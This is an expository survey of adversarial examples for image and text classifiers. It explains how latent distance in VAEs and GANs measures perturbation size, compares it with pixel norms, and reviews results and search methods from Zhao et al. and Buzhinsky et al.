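# Latent-space distance for adversarial examples, and defences that bound latent values

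## Adversarial examples, generators and latent codes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images, where the alteration can change the predicted label yet be too faint for a person to see. Researchers usually measure the size of the alteration by comparing pixels, but pixel differences are a poor guide to what has changed in a picture. Since about 2017 they have also measured it inside a generative model, a network that turns a short vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The distance between two images' codes, called the latent distance, may follow changes of meaning more closely than pixel differences do. A defender can also learn the normal range of each number in the code from clean data and check an input's code against it.

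### Pixel budgets and the attacker's access

Write $x$ for the source, the original input that a classifier $f$ labels correctly as $y$. In the notation of Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, an adversarial example is $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ with $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$. Without a limit on $\delta$ the definition is empty, since an attacker could swap a picture of a 7 for a picture of a 1 and claim success. Attacks therefore come with a budget, a ceiling on the size of $\delta$. For an image of $n$ pixels with values between 0 and 1, the common measures are

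$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and pixel RMSE (root mean squared error) is that distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which makes it comparable across images of different sizes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses typical L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

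Thickening the strokes of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, which has 784 pixels, might brighten 60 pixels along the edges by 0.8 each. This change has an L-infinity norm of 0.8, an L2 norm of about 6.2 and an RMSE of about 0.22. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 in a speckled pattern gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an RMSE of 0.1. The speckle is the smaller change by all three measures, and only the speckle fits within the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3. Yet the thickened 7 looks more like something a person might have written, since a different pen could have produced it. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) make the same point in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* about slight rotations and shifts, which change a great many pixels but mean little to a viewer.

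What an attacker can do with a budget depends on access. With full access to the model (the white-box case), the attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel, that is, which way to nudge the pixel so that the loss goes up. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts $\delta$ back to the budget wherever it has overshot, and repeats. This is an approximate solution to

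$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training drives down and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Stutz and colleagues ran 40 such steps from each of five random starting points, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and stopped as soon as the label changed.

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can build an adversarial example against a substitute model and rely on transfer, since examples that work on one classifier often work on another, or can search by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues took the second approach, sending altered inputs to the target and checking its outputs. This let them attack random forests (collections of decision trees, which have no gradients) and the public Google Translate service as of October 2017. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues,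 2020) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's architecture but has its training data or similar data. This is a weaker assumption than white-box access, but it is enough for working with latent codes, because training a generator requires data but no classifier.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that maps an image to a latent code and a decoder that maps the code back to an image. The decoder is therefore a generator. The difference between the input and output images is the reconstruction error. A plain autoencoder trained only to keep that error low may scatter its codes anywhere in the latent space, so that a code picked at random decodes to a meaningless image.

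The variational autoencoder, or VAE, puts the codes in order. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, set it up as follows. For an input $x$ the encoder returns two numbers for each latent factor $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The training procedure then draws a code at random around the mean, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is noise from a standard normal distribution. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the network, so gradients can still flow back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the encoder. The decoder turns $z$ into an image, and both networks change together to reduce

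$$L(x) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)}_{\text{KL term}}.$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives the original image high probability. For real-valued pixels with Gaussian noise, it amounts to a squared pixel error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for $x$ is from the prior, a standard normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every factor.

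Suppose one factor tracks stroke thickness, and for a thick 7 the encoder returns a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The KL term for that factor is then about 2.25. It would be zero if the encoder returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but then the decoder would learn nothing about thickness from that factor. So using a factor improves the training objective only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL term. The resulting codes cluster around zero, and nearby codes decode to similar images. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the mean as the image's code.

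### Generative adversarial networks and their inverters

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which is why Zhao and colleagues preferred a generative adversarial network, or GAN, for their latent attacks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generator $G$ turns random vectors $z$ into images, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training plays one against the other:

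$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\right].$$

Each training round draws a batch of real images and a batch of random vectors, updates the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and then updates the generator so that the discriminator mistakes more of its images for real. Ideally, the generated images end up with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real. Neural networks are not guaranteed to reach this result. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the objective is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence results do not apply. Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein GAN, a later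 variant that trains more stably, but still had to balance the sizes of their networks carefully.

A GAN maps latent codes to images but provides no inverse mapping, so only generated images come with the codes needed to measure latent distance. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2018) finds codes for real images by projecting them into the latent space of a trained GAN, using reconstruction loss to evaluate the result. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods that followed, all of which look for a code from which the generator faithfully reproduces the given image.

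One method is to train an encoder for the existing generator, an inverter $I$. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{D}(z, I(G(z)))\right].$$

The first term penalises the error in reconstructing real images from the codes the inverter gives them. The second penalises the inverter for failing to recover random codes from the images generated from them. $\mathcal{D}$ is the L2 distance for images, and $\lambda$ was 1. The second term matters because an inverter can achieve a low reconstruction error while mapping real images to codes unlike any the generator was trained on. The codes had 64 numbers for MNIST and 128 for the church and tower images from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs.

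Gradient descent can improve the latent code an inverter predicts. *Augmentation-Interpolative AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Few-Shot Image Generation* (2020) describes doing this for an MNIST GAN and a larger one. The inverter is first trained on generated images, whose codes are known exactly, and then each target image's code is adjusted directly for 1,000 further steps. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning the inverter's code improved their adversarial examples. Even so, the image $G(I(x))$ is never quite $x$, and if the generator cannot produce a certain kind of 7, no code for that 7 will be right.

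### Disentanglement and its price

A latent code can describe an image well and still be hard to interpret, for example when stroke thickness depends on a dozen numbers that also affect slant and width. A code is disentangled if changing one latent factor changes one visible property and leaves the others unchanged. Kim and Mnih (2018) use essentially this definition in *Disentangling by Factorising*, but concede that it is simplistic because it does not allow for properties that vary together. Some properties of real handwriting surely vary together.

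Wang and colleagues encoded MNIST digits in 20 latent factors and looked at how each one changed the decoded image. Factor 13 controlled stroke thickness, factor 16 rotation, and factor 17 horizontal scale. They used a larger code for CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes per image. The code had 256 feature maps, each a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, and they treated each grid as one latent factor. Single grids appeared to govern lighting, smiling, beard and age. This code holds over a million numbers, compared with 12,288 in each image at the size they give, so it is hardly a compact description.

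An ordinary VAE only weakly encourages factors to line up with properties. Its prior is the same in every direction, so a code that mixes thickness and rotation across two factors can match the prior as well as one that separates them. The first popular remedy was β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2016. Its only change is to multiply the KL term by a number $\beta$ greater than 1.

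Why this works, and what it costs, becomes clear once one averages the KL term over the whole dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average into three parts:

$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\textstyle\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{per-factor KL}}.$$

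Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes pooled over all training images, and $p$ is the prior. Mutual information measures how much information the code carries about the image. Total correlation measures how strongly the factors depend on one another, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The last term keeps each factor's own distribution close to the standard normal. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on all three. The penalty on total correlation is the useful one, because it discourages codes in which one factor predicts another. The penalty on mutual information removes detail from the code, and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes the poorer reconstructions to this loss of information in the bottleneck.

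The obvious fix is to penalise total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE does this by adding $\gamma$ times the total correlation to the VAE's ordinary loss. Computing total correlation exactly is impractical, so they estimated it. They shuffled each factor separately across a batch of codes, so that the thickness value of one digit landed beside the rotation value of another. This kept the same values for each factor but removed the dependence between factors. They then trained a small classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones and calculated the estimate from its output. Chen and colleagues independently reached an equivalent objective, which they called β-TCVAE, and estimated total correlation from weighted batches without an extra network.

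Kim and Mnih tested the two penalties on 737,280 synthetic images of simple shapes, for which they knew the true position, size and orientation. Their score measures how reliably one can identify the property held fixed across a set of images from the latent factor that varies least. At a reconstruction error of about 45 for both methods, the best FactorVAE setting averaged around 0.82 and the best β-VAE setting around 0.73. The models still struggled with orientation, and neither captured shape robustly. A low total correlation alone does not show that a model has learned these properties, because a code that ignores the image also has independent factors. Kim and Mnih therefore compare methods only at equal reconstruction error.

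Wang and colleagues combined these ideas. They used the total-correlation penalty and also trained the encoder to remove information about which digit was in the image, so that thickness would mean the same for a 7 as for a 3. To recover sharpness, they measured reconstruction error partly by the features of a GAN's discriminator instead of raw pixels.

### On and off the data manifold

Nearly every possible image made of 784 grey values looks like static. Handwritten digits occupy a thin region in the space of all such images, called the data manifold. Changing a few properties of a digit, such as thickness, slant or width, moves it around within this region. Nobody has an exact equation for the manifold of real images, so researchers approximate it by the set of images that a generator can produce.

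The manifold separates the two altered 7s from earlier. Thickening the strokes moves the image along the manifold to another plausible digit. Speckle moves it off, into a part of pixel space where natural digits do not lie. An adversarial example can be of either kind, and Stutz and colleagues set out to learn which kind ordinary pixel attacks produce. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, rotated, sheared and scaled by known formulas, so that they had the true generator. For each adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ they searched for the nearest image on the manifold,

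$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = G(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2,$$

while holding the font and the letter fixed. The nearest image was almost always the source itself. The distance from $\tilde{x}$ to the manifold therefore roughly equalled the full size of the perturbation, which means that the attack had left the manifold at close to a right angle.

They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, but the evidence is weaker. They had no true generator for EMNIST, so they approximated the manifold around each source by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. A purely random step in 784 dimensions would also be almost perpendicular to such a space, and would end at a distance from it of about 97 per cent of the step's length. The EMNIST result therefore shows that the direction of pixel attacks depends little on the manifold, but not that they move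 straight away from it.

Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found such examples by altering latent codes and decoding the result, and reported that they were considerably harder to obtain than ordinary ones. In one, an 8 had lost its tail; in another, from a set of clothing images, a pullover had lost its collar. Moving along the manifold can gradually turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is right. Their definition therefore requires that the true label remain the most probable one for the altered image. In practice they enforced this by training a separate generator for each class, so that a generator of 5s should produce only 5s, however far the code moves. This safeguard depends on the quality of the generator, and Stutz and colleagues admit that some images from their learned generators, including an irregular letter A, strictly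 lay off the true manifold, and that their faces were limited by what the CelebA generator could produce.

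## Measuring how far an adversarial example has moved

In a 28 by 28 image whose pixels are all either 0 or 1, a horizontal bar of 8 pixels, with a stem of 19 pixels running down from below its right end, makes a crude 7. Shifting the 7 one column to the right changes two pixels in each of its 20 rows, so 40 pixels change and the RMSE is $\sqrt{40/784} \approx 0.226$. Deleting the seven bar pixels to the left of the stem from the original image leaves a vertical line of 20 pixels, which anyone would read as a 1, but the RMSE is only $\sqrt{7/784} \approx 0.094$.

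The shifted 7 is more than twice as far from the source as the 1 is, measured by pixel RMSE. The L2 norm gives the same ratio, and the L-infinity norm is 1 in both cases because some pixels flip completely. An attacker limited to an RMSE of 0.15 could turn the 7 into a 1 but couldn't move it sideways by a single column.

Text has the same problem. A common measure is string edit distance, the minimum number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. A single replacement turns "the man is not sleeping" into "the man is now sleeping", which means the opposite. Changing "not sleeping" to "awake" keeps the meaning but takes at least seven edits.

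Zhao and colleagues (first preprinted in 2017) argued that neither pixel RMSE nor edit distance corresponds to the semantic distance underlying the data manifold, so they measured the change between latent codes instead. Others have since similarly criticised measures designed for pixel attacks. *Latent Magic* (2023), which alters codes in the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, argues that the resulting adversarial examples need their own evaluation metric.

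Any advantage latent distance has over pixel distance comes from the generator's training data, so latent distance will not automatically give the right result for the two altered 7s. A generator trained on digits in many positions is likely to use part of its code for position, and a one-column shift should then be a short step in latent space. MNIST's digits are all centred, so a generator trained on MNIST has few examples of sideways movement and may have no short step for it.

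### The nearest code that changes the prediction

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (February 2017) describes an attack that alters an image until the encoder gives it nearly the same latent code as a different image. The attack measures the distance between codes with the L2 norm, on the assumption that the latent space is approximately Euclidean, so that straight-line distance is meaningful there. Zhao and colleagues later used the same kind of distance to measure how far an adversarial example lies from its source.

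With $G$ for the generator and $I$ for the inverter, their definition is

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; f(G(z)) \neq f(x), \qquad \Delta z = \|z^* - I(x)\|.$$

Let $z^*$ be the code nearest to the source's code $I(x)$ among those whose decoded images get a different prediction. Its image $G(z^*)$ is the adversarial example, and the distance from $I(x)$ to $z^*$ is the latent distance $\Delta z$. If an attack changes only one factor, as the attack of Wang and colleagues does, the latent distance is the size of that change.

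Zhao and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy dataset whose points lie along a curve and a classifier whose decision boundary is a horizontal line. For a source point below the line, the nearest point with a different prediction is directly above it, where no real data lies. The nearest such point on the curve is to the left. Their method returns the point on the curve, while a gradient attack in the input space may return the one directly above the source.

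The definition compares $f(G(z))$ with the classifier's prediction $f(x)$, not the true label, so it works on unlabelled data. It measures distance from the source's latent code $I(x)$, but the generator never reproduces the source exactly. If the classifier gives $G(I(x))$ a different label from $x$, the distance is zero, and the change in label is due entirely to reconstruction error.

### Searching in rings

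Nobody can solve that minimisation exactly, because the generator and the classifier are both complicated functions. Zhao and colleagues also wanted their method to work on black-box classifiers, whose gradients are unavailable. They therefore searched by random sampling, in two ways.

The simpler method, iterative stochastic search, works outwards in thin rings:

1. Compute the source's code $I(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
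2. Draw $N$ random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, and add each to the source's code.
3. Decode all $N$ codes and ask the classifier for its prediction on each.
4. If no prediction differs from $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the code closest to $I(x)$ among those that changed the prediction.

For images, they used rings of width 0.01 with 5,000 samples each. Finding an adversarial example at distance 1.6 therefore takes about 160 rings and 800,000 queries to the classifier. For text, they drew 100 samples per ring.

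Hybrid shrinking search instead starts by drawing $N$ samples from the whole region between 0 and a large upper limit. If any sample changes the prediction, the closest one that does sets the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0. If none does, the lower limit moves up to the midpoint, so that the next $N$ samples cover the outer half more densely. Once the two limits are within $\Delta r$ of each other, the search moves inwards from the best code so far, one thin ring at a time, and stops after a set number of consecutive rings without success. Zhao and colleagues found this about four times faster, with similar results, and used it to compare classifiers.

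Either search can only overestimate the distance, since a closer adversarial code may exist that no sample hit. The overestimate is probably large. In 64 dimensions, if the prediction changes across a flat boundary at distance $t$ from the source's code, nearly all random directions run almost parallel to that boundary. With 5,000 samples per ring, the outward search would typically first cross it at a radius of about $2t$. The overestimate can distort comparisons between classifiers if it is larger for some than for others. For example, a classifier whose errors sit in a small pocket right beside the source may get a large distance because no sample fell into the pocket.

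### More accurate classifiers need larger changes

Zhao and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers on 100 MNIST test images, ten per digit. The classifiers were a random forest of five trees and LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998.

They also attacked three classifiers for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They altered only the second sentence. An encoder turned it into 300 numbers, an inverter mapped those to a latent code of 100 numbers, and a generator and decoder turned altered codes back into sentences. The simplest classifier averages word vectors, the second (an LSTM) reads the words in sequence, and the third (a TreeLSTM) follows the sentence's grammatical structure. They ran these on 1,260 test sentences.

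| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Share of inputs where it had the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits: LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment: word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment: LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment: TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

Two codes drawn at random from a 64-dimensional standard normal distribution lie about 11.3 apart, so the digit distances are around 11 and 14 per cent of the distance between two unrelated digits. The sentence distances are smaller, but they can't be compared with the digit distances because they come from a different generator.

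In one of the entailment examples, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second is "The man is walking his dog". The classifier that averages word vectors changed its prediction from contradiction to entailment when the second sentence became "The man is walking by the dog". The TreeLSTM changed its prediction, to neutral, only when the second sentence became "A man is winning a race". Both altered sentences still contradict the first, so both predictions are wrong, but the TreeLSTM's error required a larger change in meaning.

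Two or three classifiers are too few to establish a trend, so Zhao and colleagues trained many more on MNIST. In one series they varied the size of a single hidden layer from 2 to 1,024 neurons. In another they kept the network fixed and varied dropout, the share of neurons switched off at random during training, from 0.9 to 0. In both series, average latent distance rose with test accuracy. They then plotted the two quantities for 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data, and reported a strong correlation. They concluded that latent distance can help evaluate a black-box classifier without labelled data.

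I think the trend is real but the conclusion needs a limit.

A classifier that outputs "3" for every image has an accuracy of about 10 per cent on MNIST, but no change to the input will alter its output, so the ring search would run forever. Large latent distances are associated with high accuracy only among classifiers that have already learned something about the task.

The trend may also arise partly because Zhao and colleagues trained one generator on all ten digits, so a large enough move in latent space can turn one digit into another. They acknowledge that they implicitly assume small latent changes preserve the class. For a perfect classifier, the search would return the distance to the nearest image that really is a different digit. Some of LeNet's larger average distance may therefore come from images that had become a different digit and that LeNet correctly classified as such.

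### What people have judged

Zhao and colleagues compared these distances with human opinion in a small pilot study. They picked 20 MNIST images, two per digit, and showed people each one with two adversarial versions, one made against a random forest and one against LeNet. Each question received 13 responses. People chose the random-forest version as closer to the original 87 per cent of the time, consistent with the shorter average distance for random-forest versions. They said 88 per cent of the random-forest versions and 71 per cent of the LeNet versions looked handwritten.

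For entailment, the study used 20 sentence pairs and collected four responses per question. People judged 81 per cent of the sentences generated to attack the LSTM to be similar to the original, compared with 58 per cent for the TreeLSTM. The order of the two models again matches their order by latent distance.

This agreement is only about which of two classifiers needs the bigger change. Nobody rated how much each image had changed, so the pilot cannot show that twice the latent distance looks like twice the change, or that latent distance ranks individual images correctly. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report pixel RMSE for the same pairs, and it might have predicted the answers just as well.

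Two 2026 works compare distances from generative models directly with human judgements, but neither tests latent distance on adversarial examples. *Image Difference Quantification Using Autoencoder-Based Latent Representations* (2026) compares an autoencoder's codes with people's quality scores in TID2013, a collection of images degraded by distortions such as noise, blur and compression. It measures distance by the angle between codes and reports that distance rises with the scores, which it interprets as agreement with human perception. That interpretation holds only if higher scores mean worse images, but in TID2013 as released they mean better ones. Unless the paper reversed the scale, its result is that distance grows as images look better, which is disagreement with human perception. Either way, the argument for latent distance concerns changes of meaning, and a blurred photograph still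 shows the same thing.

The result in *FoMo* (2026) is much stronger, but it concerns another kind of distance. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many steps. *FoMo* makes variants of a reference image whose generation splits off from the reference's at different steps, and measures distance by the step at which they split. Thirty participants gave 1,982 responses on 190 reference images, and their similarity rankings matched the order of the splits with a rank correlation of 0.970 (1 would be a perfect match). So a generative model can provide a distance that agrees with human judgments, at least for images made by that process. There is no comparable result for the distance between two codes in a GAN or VAE.

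### From distance to probability

Zhao and colleagues did not justify measuring latent distance with the L2 norm. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) derive this choice from probability in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, first released as a preprint in March 2020. They show that, under a natural kind of noise, the likelihood of a change to a latent code depends only on the change's L2 norm.

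Let $z$ be a code of $n$ numbers from a standard normal distribution. Their noise replaces it with

$$z' = \frac{z + e\,d}{\sqrt{1+e^2}},$$

where $d$ is a fresh draw from the same distribution and $e$ sets the noise level. The denominator keeps the noisy codes plausible. Each coordinate of $z$ has variance 1 and each coordinate of $e\,d$ has variance $e^2$, so their sum has variance $1 + e^2$, and dividing by $\sqrt{1+e^2}$ brings it back to 1. The noisy codes as a group then have exactly the distribution that the generator saw in training. With $e$ near 0 the noise hardly changes the code, and with very large $e$ it replaces the code with an unrelated one.

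When $e = 1$, the formula becomes $z' = (z + d)/\sqrt{2}$. If one factor tracks stroke thickness and is 1.5 for the source, the formula shrinks it to $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$ and adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.71. About two thirds of the noisy codes have a thickness between 0.35 and 1.77. Without the denominator, each factor would have a standard deviation of 1.41 across the dataset. A typical 64-number code would then have a length of 11.3, nearly five standard deviations above the usual length of about 8 for the generator's inputs. The decoded image could be nonsense, and misclassifying it would not show a flaw in the classifier.

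Buzhinsky and colleagues call the pull towards zero decay. At $e = 1$ it shortens the code by a factor of $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 29.3 per cent. What remains is the perturbation $\Delta = z' - z/\sqrt{1+e^2}$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance $e^2/(1+e^2)$ in each coordinate. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log p(\Delta) = c - \frac{1+e^2}{2e^2}\,\|\Delta\|_2^2,$$

where $c$ depends on $e$ and $n$ but not on $\Delta$. At $e = 1$ the fraction equals 1, so a perturbation of length 1 has a log-likelihood 3 higher than one of length 2, which makes it about 20 times as likely. All perturbations of the same length are equally likely, whatever their direction. To demand that an adversarial perturbation be at least so likely is therefore to put a ceiling on its L2 norm, and the latent ball, the set of codes within a fixed distance of a centre, follows from the noise model.

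The argument depends on the normal distribution. Buzhinsky and colleagues point out that noise from a Laplace distribution would lead to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, but adding it would not preserve the distribution of the codes. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) extends the probabilistic view and drops the explicit formula for distance. One version fine-tunes a generative model on the source image alone, then measures how close another image is by the probability the tuned model gives it.

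The length of a standard normal code grows with the square root of its number of dimensions, $n$, so Buzhinsky and colleagues divide every latent distance by $\sqrt{n}$, the same scaling that turns a pixel L2 norm into RMSE. A typical code then has a scaled length of 1, whether it has 64 dimensions or 511. On this scale, the distances that Zhao and colleagues found for digits become 0.155 and 0.201, and the TreeLSTM's 0.26 becomes 0.026.

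### Searching with gradients

Buzhinsky and colleagues assume white-box access, so they can follow gradients back through the classifier and the generator to the code. To keep the true class fixed, they train a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, or use one that takes the class as an input. For a source of class $i$ they minimise

$$O(\Delta) = s_i - \max_{j \neq i} s_j, \qquad \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \rho,$$

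where $s_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ on the image decoded from the decayed code plus $\Delta$. A positive value of $O$ means that the right class still leads, and a negative value means that another has overtaken it. The search is the same stepwise gradient attack as in pixel space, with $\Delta$ confined to a latent ball of radius $\rho$.

To find the *smallest* successful perturbation, they start with a generous $\rho$ of 2.5 and take small steps from $\Delta = 0$ until the prediction changes. They can then restart from random points inside a ball no larger than the perturbation just found, so any new successful perturbation is no larger. This still gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, but on faces and scenes the resulting images were perceptually close to the originals, and closer than those of Zhao and colleagues. However, the method cannot handle random forests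 or text.

Directed search finds errors that random noise almost never finds. On one face or scene image that was difficult for an ordinary classifier, the classifier was still correct for 82.5 per cent of random perturbations at $e = 0.5$. On photographs of faces, gradient search changed an ordinary classifier's answer with an average scaled length of 0.088, an eighth of the length of a random perturbation at $e = 1$, which is about 0.71.

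These searches yield two kinds of metric. Latent adversarial severity is the average scaled length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Latent adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs for which the search finds no such perturbation within a fixed $\rho$. Both can be computed on generated images, whose codes are known, or on reconstructions of real images. The baselines are the classifier's accuracy on generated images and its accuracy on reconstructed images, both without an adversary.

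Latent L2 budgets remain in use. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies them to concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict properties that people have names for, then use those to predict the class.

### Latent robustness and clean accuracy

Buzhinsky and colleagues trained 15 small convolutional networks for each of three tasks: classifying MNIST digits, predicting the gender label of CelebA faces, and telling bedrooms from churches in LSUN. Each set of 15 had five groups of three, trained in different ways. The first group had a single pass of training, and the second had ordinary training. The third was also trained on images with small distortions of shape and colour, the fourth was trained on images with heavy pixel noise, and the fifth was trained on both. The groups differ in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and in pixel robustness, because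 training on noise makes a classifier more robust to pixel attacks.

The numbers below are group averages for the two photographic tasks. Pixel distance is the average RMSE of the smallest successful pixel perturbation, with pixel values from −1 to 1. The latent columns are for attacks that start from reconstructed images at $e = 1$, and the last column uses $\rho = 0.1$.

| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent severity | Latent adversarial accuracy |
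|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: single pass | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.065 | 16.9% |
| Faces: ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 26.3% |
| Faces: distortions | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.084 | 25.4% |
| Faces: noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.079 | 18.8% |
| Faces: both | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.074 | 16.3% |
| Scenes: single pass | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.056 | 27.2% |
| Scenes: ordinary | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.086 | 39.5% |
| Scenes: distortions | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.088 | 37.2% |
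| Scenes: noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.087 | 29.4% |
| Scenes: both | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.082 | 22.7% |

On faces, the five groups rank in the same order by clean accuracy and by latent severity, but in a different order by pixel robustness. Compared with ordinary training, noise training made the smallest successful pixel change about four times as large, but latent severity fell from 0.088 to 0.079. Buzhinsky and colleagues conclude that latent robustness is associated with clean accuracy. They found no evidence that making a classifier more robust to pixel attacks makes it more robust to latent ones.

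The results for scenes fit the claim less clearly. The noise-trained group has the lowest clean accuracy of the five groups but nearly the highest latent severity. Latent adversarial accuracy fits the claim better, since the two groups with the highest clean accuracy also score highest on it. Across faces and scenes together, pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with latent severity and a negative one with latent adversarial accuracy. Buzhinsky and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of robustness inconclusive and suggest that the metrics' different search strategies may be the reason.

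Their tentative explanation for why latent robustness follows accuracy starts with the noise, which leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. A classifier's average accuracy is therefore the same on noisy codes as on clean ones. For linear classifiers, accuracy under normal noise exactly determines the distance to the decision boundary. If something similar held in latent space, clean accuracy would largely determine latent distance.

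A rough calculation suggests that, for faces at least, latent severity adds little information to the error rate. Suppose the boundary between the two face classes is flat in latent space and lies $t$ from the origin. A standard normal code then falls on the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ordinary group's error rate of 2.4 per cent gives $t \approx 1.98$. Dividing by $\sqrt{511}$, since the code has 511 numbers, gives a scaled distance of 0.087, close to the measured severity of 0.088. The same calculation gives 0.070 for the single-pass group, against a measured 0.065, and 0.078 for the noise-trained group, against 0.079. It fails for the noise-trained group on scenes, where it predicts 0.065 but the search found 0.087.

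Results were more mixed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five ready-made classifiers on it, using only generated images. Clean accuracy correlated with the latent robustness metrics at 0.47 to 0.68, and pixel robustness now correlated positively with them too, at 0.16 to 0.57. The one classifier trained for pixel robustness withstood pixel changes about 14 times as large as the most accurate classifier did. Its latent severity at $e = 1$ was 0.098, compared with 0.091 for the most accurate classifier, but its clean accuracy was only 52.2 per cent, compared with 72.2. Five classifiers are too few to settle the matter, but these results do not show the clear pattern found with faces.

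### How much the generator decides

All these numbers depend on the generator. Zhao and colleagues and Buzhinsky and colleagues both used 64-number codes for MNIST, but the average scaled distance was 0.201 for Zhao's LeNet and 0.359 for Buzhinsky's ordinary classifiers at $e = 1$. Buzhinsky's gradient search should have found shorter perturbations than Zhao's random sampling. The most likely reason it didn't is that a generator trained only on 5s has no short path to a 6. Latent distances are barely comparable unless the classifiers were tested with the same generator and the same search.

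Poor image quality also distorts the result. Generated faces needed smaller perturbations than reconstructed ones (0.066 against 0.088 for the ordinary group). Buzhinsky and colleagues attribute this to the generated faces' lower quality, which makes the classifier less confident even before the perturbation. *GREAT Score* (2023), which also evaluates robustness on generated images, found that its results varied with the quality of the GAN.

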